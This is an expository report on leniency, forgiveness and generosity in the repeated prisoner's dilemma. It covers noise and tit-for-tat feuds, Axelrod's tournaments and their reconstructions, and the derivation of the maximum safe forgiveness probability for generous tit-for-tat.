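# Leniency and Forgiveness in Repeated Games of Cooperation

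## What do leniency and forgiveness mean in a repeated game?

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is game theory's standard model of cooperation between two self-interested parties who have no contract or court to rely on. Because the same two players meet repeatedly, each can punish the other tomorrow for a bad turn today, and that threat can be enough to keep both cooperating. Leniency and forgiveness soften the threat. A lenient player lets a first offence go unpunished, while a forgiving player punishes it and then goes back to cooperating. Part of the literature treats the two words as synonyms, but they describe decisions that come at different moments and carry different risks.

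### The game

In a single round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R, and if both defect, each gets the punishment payoff P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Theorists usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that a pair cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating. A player earns a higher payoff by defecting whatever the partner does, since T > R and P > S, but if both defect, each gets P instead of the R they would have got by cooperating.

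The donation game is the simplest case. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the partner b, with b greater than c, while defecting changes neither player's payoff. That makes R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an experiment at Harvard by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, used a version with c = 2 points and b = 8. Two cooperators earned 6 points each, a lone defector earned 8 while the partner lost 2, and two defectors earned nothing. Defecting instead of cooperating always gains a player exactly c, whatever the partner does. This simplifies the arithmetic, but it need not hold in other prisoner's dilemmas.

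Two players who meet only once do best by defecting. Repetition changes this if nobody knows which round is the last. Players who know the last round have reason to defect in it, then in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Models therefore usually include a continuation probability δ, the chance that another round follows the current one. Fudenberg and colleagues set δ at 7/8, which gives eight rounds on average. The closer δ is to 1, the more future payoffs matter relative to the gain from defecting now. Much of the theory assumes that the game never ends and that players care about their average payoff per round.

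A strategy is a rule that gives a player's next move, or the probability of each move, for every possible history of play. Strategies can be arbitrarily complicated, so theorists sort them by how many past rounds they take into account. A rule based on one past round has four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. A rule based on two past rounds has sixteen, and Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, counts 65,536 deterministic rules of this kind. Reactive strategies are simpler still, because they depend only on the partner's last move. A reactive strategy consists of the probability p of cooperating after the partner cooperated and the probability q of cooperating after the partner defected.

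### Why retaliation works when nobody slips

Tit-for-tat (TFT) means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, so p = 1 and q = 0. Grim means cooperating until the first defection and then defecting for ever. Both are forms of strict reciprocity, because each answers every defection with defection at once. Suppose a player faces either of them in the donation game and considers defecting in every round. The comparison takes two lines:

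- Cooperating throughout earns b − c in every round, which comes to (b − c)/(1 − δ) in expectation.
- Defecting throughout earns b in the first round and 0 in every later one, which comes to b.

Cooperating with a tit-for-tat player is at least as good as always defecting when b − c ≥ b(1 − δ), or **δ ≥ c/b**. In the Harvard version, b = 8 and c = 2, so the threshold is 1/4, far below the actual δ of 7/8. Against a tit-for-tat player, another tit-for-tat player could expect 48 points per match and a constant defector 8.

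Instead of defecting constantly, a player facing tit-for-tat might alternate between defecting and cooperating. In *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, Axelrod (2000) restates his theorem, which covers every possible deviation. A player facing tit-for-tat can do no better than play tit-for-tat when δ exceeds both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). The first fraction comes from constant defection and the second from alternation. In the donation game, T − R is c, and T − P and R − S are both b, so both conditions reduce to the one above.

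Grim imposes the heaviest possible penalty, so no other strategy can sustain cooperation where Grim cannot. In the donation game, however, it has no advantage over tit-for-tat, since both need δ to be at least c/b. These results assume that players always do what they intend and always see what their partner did. Strict reciprocity does much worse when players make mistakes.

### Four ways of going easy

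Suppose a partner defects in round 3 and cooperates in every other round, whatever the other player does. A tit-for-tat player defects in round 4 and returns to cooperation in round 5. A Grim player defects from round 4 to the end. A tit-for-two-tats (TF2T) player, who defects only after the partner has defected twice in a row, never reacts. Tit-for-tat is forgiving but not lenient, Grim is neither, and TF2T is lenient. TF2T is also forgiving, because if the partner defects in both rounds 3 and 4, the TF2T player defects in round 5 and cooperates again in round 6.

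Fudenberg and colleagues defined leniency and forgiveness after asking the participants in their experiment how they had played. Many described giving an opponent "the benefit of the doubt" on the first defection, which the economists called leniency. They used forgiveness to mean a willingness to return to cooperation after the partner had defected. A player who remembers only one round cannot be lenient, because such a player cannot tell a first defection from a fifth. Forgiveness can be conditional or unconditional. A tit-for-tat player resumes cooperation only when the partner has done so, whereas a strategy called T2 defects for two rounds and then returns to cooperation regardless of what the partner did meanwhile.

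Generosity means forgiving defections at random. A player using generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) always cooperates after cooperation, and after each defection still cooperates with a fixed probability q. This can look like leniency, but a partner who set out to cheat would notice the difference fairly soon. If q is 1/3, a partner who always defects still receives cooperation in about a third of the rounds, whereas a TF2T player would stop cooperating after two defections. The TF2T player is more permissive toward a partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating, because the TF2T player never sees two defections in a row and so never retaliates, while the GTFT player retaliates after about two out of three defections.

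Finally, a grace period is a stated allowance, such as leaving the partner's first two defections, or any defections in the first three rounds, unpunished. The term is more common in loan contracts than in game theory. It overlaps with leniency, since a player who honours the allowance does not retaliate at once, but the allowance runs out. A TF2T player will pardon lone defections in rounds 3, 7 and 20, because the partner's next cooperative move resets the count each time. Under an allowance of two defections, the one in round 20 would bring punishment. The partner may also know the terms in advance and plan around them.

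The table sorts nine strategies by the first two of these properties. GTFT is hard to classify because chance determines whether its player lets a first defection pass.

| Strategy | Rule | Lenient? | Forgiving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate (ALLC) | Cooperate whatever the partner does | Without limit | Never punishes, so has nothing to return from |
| Always defect (ALLD) | Defect whatever the partner does | No | No |
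| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | Cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move | No | Yes |
| Grim | Cooperate until either player defects, then defect for ever | No | No |
| Lenient Grim (Grim2) | Cooperate until two rounds in a row contain a defection by either player, then defect for ever | Yes | No |
| Tit-for-two-tats (TF2T) | Defect only after the partner has defected twice in a row | Yes | Yes |
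| Two-tits-for-two-tats (2TF2T) | As TF2T, but punish for two rounds | Yes | Yes |
| Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) | Copy cooperation always; after a defection, cooperate with probability q | Only by chance | Yes |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) | Cooperate if both players made the same move last round, otherwise defect | No | Only after mutual defection |

Axelrod describes a Grim player as reacting only to the partner's defections, while in the Harvard experiment's definition a player's own defection also triggers the punishment. This difference matters only when someone defects by accident. A win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) player repeats a move that earned a high payoff and drops one that earned a low payoff. If a WSLS player defects to punish a partner and the partner cooperates, the player therefore keeps defecting. The player returns to cooperation only after both have defected.

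### Two vocabularies

Researchers in different disciplines describe tit-for-tat in opposite ways because they mean different things by forgiveness. Axelrod, a political scientist, calls it "completely forgiving" once it has answered one defection with one punishment. He is referring to what happens after the punishment. *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games*, an evolutionary study of players who can sometimes see each other's moves, calls it a "non-forgiving" version of GTFT. There, forgiveness means that the player might skip the punishment altogether.

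Biologists generally use "forgiveness" to mean not punishing a defection, and they measure it by q, the probability of cooperating after a co-player defects. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, write that a player forgives defections with probability q, and elsewhere call q a level of generosity. Nowak uses "lenient" for a population whose reciprocators drift towards always cooperating, which in a reactive strategy would also be a rise in q. Biologists use these terms loosely partly because, in a model with one round of memory, the same q determines both whether a player overlooks a first defection and whether the player ends a long feud, so the economists' distinction between leniency and forgiveness does not apply.

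From here on, this report uses leniency and forgiveness as economists do. Leniency means delaying punishment, and forgiveness means returning to cooperation after punishing. In models with one round of memory, q is the forgiveness probability, the chance that a player cooperates right after their partner has defected.

### Two kinds of mistake

Leniency and forgiveness would matter much less if every defection were deliberate. Theorists therefore add two kinds of error, called noise, to their models. In an execution error, a player makes the opposite move from the one intended. In a perception error, the player makes the intended move but the partner misreads it.

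Fudenberg and colleagues studied execution errors by having the computer flip each intended move with probability 1/8 in their main treatments. Players learned when their own move had been flipped, but their partners saw only the resulting move, not whether it was intended. Such errors lower payoffs even between two people who never mean to defect. With b = 8 and c = 2, they average 5.25 points a round instead of 6. Some models make errors asymmetric. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025), which deals with cooperation based on reputation, lets an intended cooperative act fail, perhaps for lack of resources, but assumes that an intended defection always succeeds.

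Perception errors create a further difficulty because the players disagree about what happened, whereas after an execution error they may disagree only about why it happened. If one player mistakenly believes that the other defected in round 5 and punishes in round 6, the other remembers cooperating and sees the punishment as an unprovoked attack.

### Equilibrium and invasion

Whether a given amount of leniency or forgiveness is safe depends on the threat, and game theorists use two main tests.

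A strategy is a Nash equilibrium if, when both players use it, neither gains by switching alone. Let π(σ, p) be the payoff of a player who uses σ against a partner who uses p. Then p is an equilibrium if π(p, p) ≥ π(σ, p) for every σ. In the donation game without errors, tit-for-tat and Grim are equilibria when δ ≥ c/b. Always defect is an equilibrium at any δ, since a player who cooperates with a constant defector loses c and gets nothing back. Repeated games tend to have many equilibria, good and bad, so the existence of a cooperative one does not mean that people will reach it.

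Although there are infinitely many possible σ, the check is easy for reactive strategies. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) uses an earlier result for games like the donation game, where a player's total payoff depends only on how often each side cooperates. If such a game is repeated forever, some unconditional strategy is always among the best replies to a reactive one. It is therefore enough to compare the reactive strategy's payoff against itself with what always cooperate and always defect would earn against it.

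Theorists call a strategy nice if its player is never the first to defect. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) call a nice strategy a partner strategy if it is also a Nash equilibrium. Two players who both use it cooperate fully, and neither can gain by switching strategies.

The other test comes from evolutionary theory, which replaces two calculating players with a population whose members meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. A new strategy, called a mutant, invades if it can spread from very small numbers. Suppose everyone plays tit-for-tat, with the payoffs and the δ of the Harvard experiment and no errors. A lone constant defector earns 8 points a match, while the residents earn 48 from one another, so it soon disappears. A lone tit-for-tat player among constant defectors also fails to spread, because it loses 2 points in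 the first round of each match and gains nothing afterwards, while the defectors earn zero from one another.

In a large population this comparison is close to the Nash test, because a rare mutant hardly affects what the residents earn. In a small group the two can give different results. Reiter and colleagues place one constant defector among fifteen generous players and ask whether the fifteen earn at least as much on average as the defector, whose presence lowers their average.

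Resisting invasion is a harder test than equilibrium because a newcomer can tie with the existing population. An unconditional cooperator in the tit-for-tat population also earns 48 points a match, since nobody there defects first. Selection neither favours nor removes this newcomer, so its numbers can grow by luck. If they grow large enough, constant defectors can invade, because they can expect 64 points from each match with an unconditional cooperator. A strategy is evolutionarily stable only if, once it is common, no rare alternative can invade, including one that only ties with it at first. Tit-for-tat is therefore not evolutionarily stable, even when players make no mistakes.

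## Why does strict reciprocity break down when players make mistakes?

Tit-for-tat (TFT) and Grim sustain cooperation by punishing every defection. Both rules punish accidental defections the same way as deliberate ones. Between two TFT players, punishing a mistake provokes punishment in return, and between two Grim players the punishment never stops.

### One slip between two tit-for-tat players

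Suppose Ann and Bob both play TFT and have cooperated for four rounds. In round 5 Ann makes an execution error and defects.

| Round | Ann | Bob | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Each copies the other's cooperation |
| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | Ann slips |
| 6 | Cooperates | Defects | Ann copies Bob's cooperation, Bob copies Ann's defection |
| 7 | Defects | Cooperates | Ann copies Bob's defection, Bob copies Ann's cooperation |
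| 8 | Cooperates | Defects | As in round 6 |

The alternation continues until someone makes another mistake. Each player gains b in one round and loses c in the next, for an average of (b − c)/2 per round. In the Harvard version of the donation game, that is 3 points instead of the 6 from mutual cooperation. Both players are forgiving in that they return to cooperation after punishing, but they never do so in the same round.

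A perception error starts the same feud. If Bob misreads Ann's cooperation in round 5 as a defection, he defects in round 6 and she copies him in round 7.

A second mistake can end the feud or make it worse. In round 9 Ann is due to defect and Bob to cooperate. If Ann cooperates by accident, both keep cooperating. If Bob defects by accident, both have defected, and each copies the other's defection until someone cooperates by mistake. The two accidents are equally likely if every move has the same chance of going wrong. Unless both players cooperate by mistake in the same round, the first such mistake only restarts the alternation, and returning to full cooperation takes at least one more.

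### Why a tiny error rate is enough

Let ε be the probability that a player's move comes out as the opposite of the one intended. Let x be the probability that a TFT player cooperates in a given round once the game has gone on for a long time. Two identical players have the same x. A TFT player cooperates either because the partner cooperated last round and no error occurred, or because the partner defected and an error reversed the retaliation. So:

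x = (1 − ε)x + ε(1 − x)

This simplifies to 2εx = ε, and therefore x = 1/2. The error rate cancels out, so two TFT players eventually cooperate half the time whether they slip once in ten moves or once in a million. In the donation game, each player loses c in half the rounds and gains b in half, so the average payoff per round is (b − c)/2, half of what full cooperation would bring.

The error rate ε doesn't affect the long-run average payoff. Errors end spells of mutual cooperation, alternating retaliation and mutual defection at the same rate, so rarer errors lengthen all the spells in the same proportion. Alternating retaliation takes up half the rounds, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection a quarter each. All four combinations of moves are then equally common, as they would be if both players tossed coins. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, each player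 averages 2.25 points a round instead of the 3 from constant mutual cooperation.

*The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) shows that the performance of tit-for-tat "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels". It also shows that a limited amount of unconditional generosity repairs the damage without exposing the player to exploitation.

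The error rate does, however, affect how quickly cooperation collapses. If both players intend to cooperate in round 1, each cooperates in round t with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)ᵗ/2. This probability falls to three quarters by about round 34 if ε is 1 percent, but only by about round 346 if ε is 0.1 percent. A pair who expect to meet only twenty times can therefore ignore a very small error rate, and Molander's result matters only when the relationship lasts long enough for mistakes to accumulate. In the Harvard experiment, matches were short but errors were frequent. Two TFT players there would cooperate in about 64 percent of rounds and earn about 3.8 points a round, well below the 5.25 earned by two people who always tried to cooperate.

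The figure of one half also depends on errors being equally likely in both directions. Suppose an intended cooperation fails with probability ε₁ and an intended defection fails with probability ε₂. The same reasoning gives x = ε₂/(ε₁ + ε₂). If players sometimes fail to cooperate but never fail to defect, both ε₂ and x are zero. Every feud then ends in mutual defection, because the pair could recover only if a player cooperated by accident, which never happens.

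### One slip between two Grim players

After one mistaken defection, two Grim players settle into mutual defection rather than alternating. If Ann defects by mistake in round 5, Bob defects from round 6 onwards. Ann also defects from round 6 if her rule counts her own defections, as the Harvard definition does, or from round 7 if it counts only Bob's. Neither player ever returns to cooperating on purpose, even if one later cooperates by accident. In the long run each player cooperates only by mistake, in a fraction ε of rounds, and earns an average of ε(b − c) per round.

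So a lower error rate delays the breakdown under Grim but makes Grim worse in the long run. The first slip by either player comes in about round 50 on average at an error rate of 1 percent, and in about round 4 at the Harvard rate of one in eight. TFT players keep half the gains from cooperation because a later mistake can end the retaliation that an earlier one started.

The severe threat deters deliberate defection but cannot prevent accidental defection. Axelrod adds that a Grim player who wrongly believes the partner defected also suffers from punishing the partner, because the partner soon retaliates almost as consistently.

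### Axelrod's two tournaments

The one-half result applies when two TFT players meet. TFT owes much of its reputation to computer tournaments in which it mostly met other rules and no move went wrong by accident. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) describes inviting game theorists from five disciplines to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each of the fourteen entries played 200 moves against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. TFT won with the highest average score, 504 points, compared with the 600 points each that two programs would earn by cooperating throughout.

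Feuds broke out even without noise, because some programs defected unprovoked. One of them, JOSS, played TFT but defected 10 percent of the time after the other player cooperated. Against TFT, JOSS did this on move 6, and the two began alternating retaliation. JOSS did it again on move 25, and both defected for the rest of the match. The final score was 241 to 236. They could not recover because JOSS never cooperated right after the other player defected, which is the case ε₂ = 0 in the algebra above.

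Axelrod sent prospective contestants in his tournament a sample program, tit-for-two-tats (TF2T), which is more lenient than tit-for-tat because it ignores isolated defections. Nobody submitted it, but he calculated that it would have won, as would either of two other programs that nobody entered. He concluded that even expert strategists undervalued forgiveness, a term he used to include leniency.

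He then sent this analysis to prospective entrants for a second tournament, which drew 62 entries from six countries. This time the players did not know the match lengths in advance. TFT won again. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith entered TF2T, which came 24th.

The entries had changed because some contestants had learned from the first tournament to be nice and forgiving, while others had learned to exploit programs that were. A program called TESTER defected on the first move, backed off if the other side ever retaliated, and otherwise settled into defecting on every other move. TF2T never retaliates against that pattern, and it earned about 227 points against TESTER, while TFT earned 452. One bad match among 63 has little effect on an overall score, but Axelrod could predict every entry's overall score from its matches with five representative programs, and TESTER was one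 of them. By his formula, TF2T's weakness against TESTER accounts for about 16 of the 27 points by which it trailed TFT. TESTER itself came only 46th, because less lenient opponents punished it.

Grim came seventh of fourteen in the first tournament and 52nd in the second, the lowest of the 39 nice programs. The games had no noise, but probing programs triggered its retaliation by defecting. Because Grim then defected for the rest of the game, a program that might have returned to cooperation after one punishment gained nothing by doing so.

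### Rebuilding the second tournament

The code for Axelrod's first tournament and the final version of the program that ran the second are lost, but the Fortran code of the second tournament's entries survives. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, made this code run on modern machines and connected it to Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of strategies. Axelrod had drawn five match lengths in advance and used them for every pair, but his account lists only four, so the researchers worked out the fifth from the reported average. They then ran the tournament 25,000 times, because some entries use random numbers and Axelrod had run it only once.

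TFT came first on average and won 63 percent of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, third in the original, won 31 percent, so with other random numbers Axelrod might well have announced a different winner. Borufsen's program played much like TFT but had routines for escaping alternating retaliation and mutual defection, both of which can follow a single mistake. Of the 63 programs, 40 changed rank, mostly by one to three places. The largest change near the top was in the rank of the program that had come second, which fell to twelfth. Its code contained an error that could carry a count of the opponent's cooperative moves over from one match to the next. Knight and colleagues corrected the error but could not tell whether it had affected the 1980 result.

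The reconstruction therefore confirms Axelrod's main finding for the programs in his tournament. It also shows that those programs were mostly cooperative, cooperating in 75 percent of moves on average. Many contestants knew that TFT had won before and wrote entries that resembled it or cooperated well with it.

### Tournaments with noise

Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1 percent chance that a player would misperceive any given move, and was surprised that TFT still came first. This is consistent with Molander, because TFT won by losing less than the other programs did. The errors caused long feuds and a good deal more defection, but another misperception often ended TFT's feuds, while many of the other programs were less forgiving and got stuck more often. TFT also met a copy of itself in only one of its fifteen matches.

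By contrast, TFT did rather poorly in a tournament that Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran in *When in Doubt* to find strategies that perform well when noise makes it hard to monitor a partner. The effective strategies were generous, which they defined as cooperating more than their partners did. The analysis of the feud would suggest this result, since a player who sometimes answers a defection with cooperation gives the pair a way out of the feud that does not depend on a lucky accident.

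When Knight and colleagues reversed 1 percent of moves at random in the reconstructed second tournament, the average cooperation rate fell from 75 to 65 percent and the ranking changed considerably. TFT dropped below Borufsen's program, which came only tenth. But the new winner was not especially generous. It cooperated in 61 percent of moves, a little less than average, while TFT cooperated in 70 percent. Programs that cooperated less than their opponents generally did better.

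Noise hurt TFT in both tournaments, but the results favor different replacements, most likely because the opposing programs differed. Contestants in 1980 had no reason to write programs that could cope with accidents, as Knight and colleagues acknowledge, and many would probably have added error correction had they known there would be noise. Generosity helps less against programs that exploit it or will not resume cooperation. Bendor (1993), in *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation*, found that imperfect monitoring creates a sharp trade-off between being cooperative and being hard to exploit, but also that noise can help certain nice strategies.

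### The ranking depends on who enters

Axelrod was aware of the problem and constructed six hypothetical versions of the second tournament, each giving one part of the field five times its actual weight. TFT won five of them and came second in the sixth. This is good evidence that the result did not depend on the exact mix of entries, but every version still used the same 63 programs.

In the first tournament, two programs largely decided which of the eight nice entries scored highest. One was DOWNING, which estimated how its opponent responded to it and chose its moves to suit. It initially assumed that opponents were unresponsive, so it defected on its first two moves. DOWNING learned from TFT's prompt punishments and prompt returns to cooperation that cooperating scored better, and TFT earned 597 points from the match. Grim earned only 207 from its match with DOWNING. Axelrod called such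 programs kingmakers because they determined which entries did well without doing well themselves.

In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) tested how much the result depended on this arrangement. Using the original match scores, they divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five in every possible way and sent each group's winner to a final. TFT won only 11 percent of these 756,756 tournaments, while a program by Tideman and Chieruzzi won 30 percent. TFT reached the final more often than any other program, but the other finalists were usually nice as well, and the kingmakers had been eliminated. Margins between nice programs were often as small as five points in 600, so the final was a weaker test of how to handle defections than the full tournament.

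A rebuilt version of the first tournament on Vincent Knight's blog, Un peu de math, put TFT eighth.

Adding new strategies can also change the result of the second tournament, though not easily. Knight and colleagues added strategies from the modern library to the original 63, trying every combination of up to four. TFT won about 85 percent of the tournaments with one newcomer, 72 percent with two, 61 percent with three and 75 percent with four. When they instead added all the strategies from Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament, two generous relatives of TFT came first and third, and TFT came fourth. One was generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) with q at about a third. When they included the whole library, making 272 strategies in all, the best of the 1980 entries was Borufsen's, in 16th place. Researchers had trained most of the strategies above it by computer, and these seemed to do well by exploiting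 weaker opponents.

The best remedy for noise depends on the other players. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that a generous version of TFT is highly effective when the other players have not adapted to noise. When they have, a contrite version, whose player accepts punishment for an accidental defection without retaliating, restores cooperation even faster.

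## How much forgiveness can a player afford?

A higher forgiveness probability q helps a player of generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) end a feud, but it also reduces the partner's penalty for defecting. In the donation game, a single comparison gives the highest q that a partner cannot exploit.

### The break-even point

Suppose Ann plays GTFT and Bob is deciding whether to cooperate in the current round. Cooperating costs him c. Ann reacts only to his last move, so whatever he plans to do later, his choice now affects only her next move. If he cooperates, she will certainly cooperate. If he defects, she will cooperate with probability q. Cooperating therefore raises his chance of receiving b in the next round by 1 − q, which is worth b(1 − q) to him. Defecting does not pay as long as b(1 − q) ≥ c, or

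**q ≤ 1 − c/b**

With b = 8 and c = 2, the ceiling is 3/4, so Ann can forgive up to three defections out of four. If she forgave four out of five, Bob would earn 6.4 points a round by always defecting and 6 by cooperating. The ceiling drops as c rises relative to b. If b is a quarter larger than c, Ann can forgive at most one defection in five.

Bob faces the same comparison in every round because Ann responds only to his last move. If one defection doesn't benefit him, no pattern of defections does, and if one does, he should defect every time. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) gives the rule for any reactive strategy. If Ann cooperates with probability p after cooperation and q after defection, one more cooperative act lowers Bob's payoff by c and raises his expected payoff in the next round by b(p − q), so he gains by cooperating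 when p − q is greater than c/b. GTFT has the largest possible p, so it can have a higher q than other reactive strategies and still deter defection.

### A game that may end, and moves that go wrong

If the game continues with probability δ, Bob collects the return on his cooperation only if there is a next round. The condition becomes δb(1 − q) ≥ c, and the ceiling becomes

**q ≤ 1 − c/(δb)**

Forgiveness and a short future weaken the threat of punishment in the same way, since Bob escapes it if Ann forgives him or if the game stops before she can retaliate. The product δ(1 − q) must be at least c/b. At q = 0 this becomes δ ≥ c/b, the condition under which tit-for-tat (TFT) deters a constant defector.

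Now let each intended move come out reversed with probability ε. After Bob cooperates, Ann cooperates with probability 1 − ε. After he defects, she means to cooperate with probability q, and allowing for her own slips she actually does so with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)q. The difference between the two is (1 − 2ε)(1 − q), which gives

**q ≤ 1 − c/(δb(1 − 2ε))**

Bob's slips do not affect the ceiling, because they reduce the expected cost and the expected return of his intention to cooperate by the same factor.

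The table shows the ceiling at four ratios of benefit to cost, ending with the continuation probability and error rate of the Harvard experiment.

| b/c | Endless game, no errors | δ = 7/8, no errors | δ = 7/8, ε = 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | None |

Errors are the reason to forgive, but they also lower the ceiling on forgiveness, because a partner whose cooperation often meets with an accidental defection has less to gain from cooperating. At a ratio of 1.5, once more than about 11.9 percent of moves go wrong, no reactive strategy, not even strict TFT, can make cooperation worth Bob's while.

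### Other prisoner's dilemmas

Outside the donation game, Bob's gain from defecting can depend on whether Ann cooperates or defects in the same round, so she has to guard against his defection in each case separately.

If Bob defects in every round, he receives T when Ann forgives him and P when she does not, an average of qT + (1 − q)P. When q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P), this average is no more than the R he would get from mutual cooperation.

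Or he might defect once and then go back to cooperating. He gains T − R in the round when he defects. In the next round he cooperates, and with probability 1 − q Ann punishes him, which leaves him with S instead of R. Defecting once does not raise his expected payoff if T − R ≤ (1 − q)(R − S), or q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S). Alternating between defection and cooperation repeats this deviation, so the same condition applies.

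Ann is safe when q meets both conditions:

**q ≤ min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}**

Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review written for physicists, credit this formula to Molander and call it the optimum of generosity when noise is weak. Molander claimed that some unconditional generosity carries no risk of exploitation, which is true up to this limit. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first term is 1/3 and the second is 1/2. A player who forgave 40 percent of defections would be safe from a constant defector, who would average 2.6 points a round. But a partner who alternated between cooperating and defecting would average 3.1, slightly more than the 3 points from cooperating throughout.

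Axelrod's theorem about TFT requires δ to be at least as large as both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). Subtracting each fraction from 1 gives the two terms in the formula above. In a game that may end, the condition for a forgiving player is the theorem's condition with δ(1 − q) in place of δ. With Axelrod's payoffs and a continuation probability of 0.9, the ceiling on q falls from 0.33 to 0.26.

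### What forgiveness buys

The gain from forgiving comes when two GTFT players meet and one of them slips. Let x again be the long-run probability that a player cooperates. The equation for two TFT players carries over, except that the chance of cooperating after a defection rises from ε to ε + (1 − 2ε)q:

x = (1 − ε)x + [ε + (1 − 2ε)q](1 − x)

Solving for x gives

**x = [ε + (1 − 2ε)q] / [1 − (1 − 2ε)(1 − q)]**

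When q = 0, the error rate cancels and x is one half, the known result for two TFT players. Any forgiveness raises x. If 1 percent of moves go wrong, each player cooperates in about 91.5 percent of rounds at q = 0.1 and about 97 percent at q = 1/3. Two players who always meant to cooperate would do so in 99 percent of rounds.

The improvement is so large because forgiveness shortens feuds. The other player retaliates against a slip with probability 1 − q, the first player retaliates against that with probability 1 − q, and so on, so a slip leads to 1/q defections on average, counting the slip itself. That is ten defections at q = 0.1 and three at q = 1/3, whereas two TFT players would keep retaliating until another accident. Each player therefore defects in roughly ε/q of rounds. The rarer mistakes are, the less forgiveness a pair needs. To cooperate in 95 percent of rounds, the players need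 a q of about 0.18 if 1 percent of moves go wrong, but only about 0.02 if 0.1 percent do.

The gains in cooperation from more forgiveness diminish quickly. At an error rate of 1 percent, increasing the probability of forgiving a defection from 0 to 1/10 raises cooperation by more than 41 percentage points, while increasing it from 1/3 to 1 adds less than two.

At the Harvard error rate of one in eight, players have more to gain from raising their forgiveness to the ceiling. In a long game, two players at the ceilings in the last column of the table would cooperate in 82.5 percent of rounds when b/c is 4, 77 percent when it is 2.5 and 71 percent when it is 2. Players who always try to cooperate would reach 87.5 percent.

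Against a constant defector, forgiveness only lowers a player's score. A GTFT player loses an average of qc per round, which with c = 2 is 0.2 points at q = 0.1 and 1.5 points at q = 0.75. The ceiling guarantees only that a partner has no reason to become a defector, and it doesn't protect a player whose partner already is one. How far below the ceiling a player should stay therefore depends on how common such partners are.

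### Exactly at the ceiling

At q = 1 − c/b, Bob gives up c points each time he cooperates and expects to gain c points from Ann's response, so he earns the same on average whatever he does. Game theorists call Ann's strategy an equalizer. Take b = 8, c = 2 and q = 3/4. If Bob always cooperates, he earns 6 points a round. If he always defects, Ann cooperates in three rounds out of four on average, and he again averages 6. If he alternates, he earns 8 in the rounds when he defects and an average of 4 in the rounds when he cooperates, for an overall average of 6.

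The proof for every possible strategy is short. Let x be the share of rounds in which Ann cooperates and y the share in which Bob does. Ann always cooperates after Bob cooperates, and she cooperates with probability 1 − c/b after he defects, so in the long run x = 1 − c/b + (c/b)y. Multiplying by b and rearranging gives bx − cy = b − c, where the left-hand side is Bob's average payoff. Glynatsi and colleagues prove a more general version that also covers delayed forms of GTFT, in which the player reacts to the partner's move from two or more rounds ago. The delay does not affect the long-run shares x and y, so the payoff stays fixed.

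Equalizers also exist in games that may end. Ichinose and Masuda (2017), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, find all equalizers with one round of memory and show that in the donation game they exist only if δ is at least c/b. For a player who always rewards cooperation, the equations reduce to q = 1 − c/(δb), the ceiling already derived. If that player also cooperates in the first round, the partner's payoff is b − c per round.

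Noise narrows the range of δ in which equalizers exist, and misreading a partner's move narrows it as much as making the wrong move does. *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (2021) gives an example in which b is 1.5 and c is 0.5. The smallest workable δ is 1/3 without errors, 0.42 at an error rate of 10 percent and 0.83 at 30 percent. No equalizer exists above an error rate of one in three. These figures match c/(b(1 − 2ε)), the formula for execution errors.

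Errors also lower the pair's payoffs even when both players forgive as much as is safe. According to Wolfe and Plotkin, two GTFT players at the ceiling in an endless game each earn b(1 − ε) − c a round, only cε less than two constant cooperators would. With the Harvard payoffs and error rate, that is 5 points a round instead of 5.25.

At the ceiling, however, Bob does equally well by cooperating or defecting, while Ann's payoff depends entirely on his choice. In the example with q = 3/4, she earns 6 points a round if he always cooperates and loses 1.5 if he always defects.

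The ceiling also depends on b, c, δ and ε, which Ann may not know exactly. Suppose she believes that b/c is 4 under Harvard conditions and sets q at 0.6, just under the ceiling for that ratio. If the true ratio is 2.5, each act of cooperation returns Bob only about two thirds of its cost. His best reply is to defect constantly, and Ann would go on cooperating in more than half of the rounds. If she instead forgives 30 percent when she could have forgiven 60, the pair cooperate in about 74 percent of rounds instead of 82. Because forgiving too much can lose her all of Bob's cooperation, it is safer to leave a margin below the estimated ceiling.

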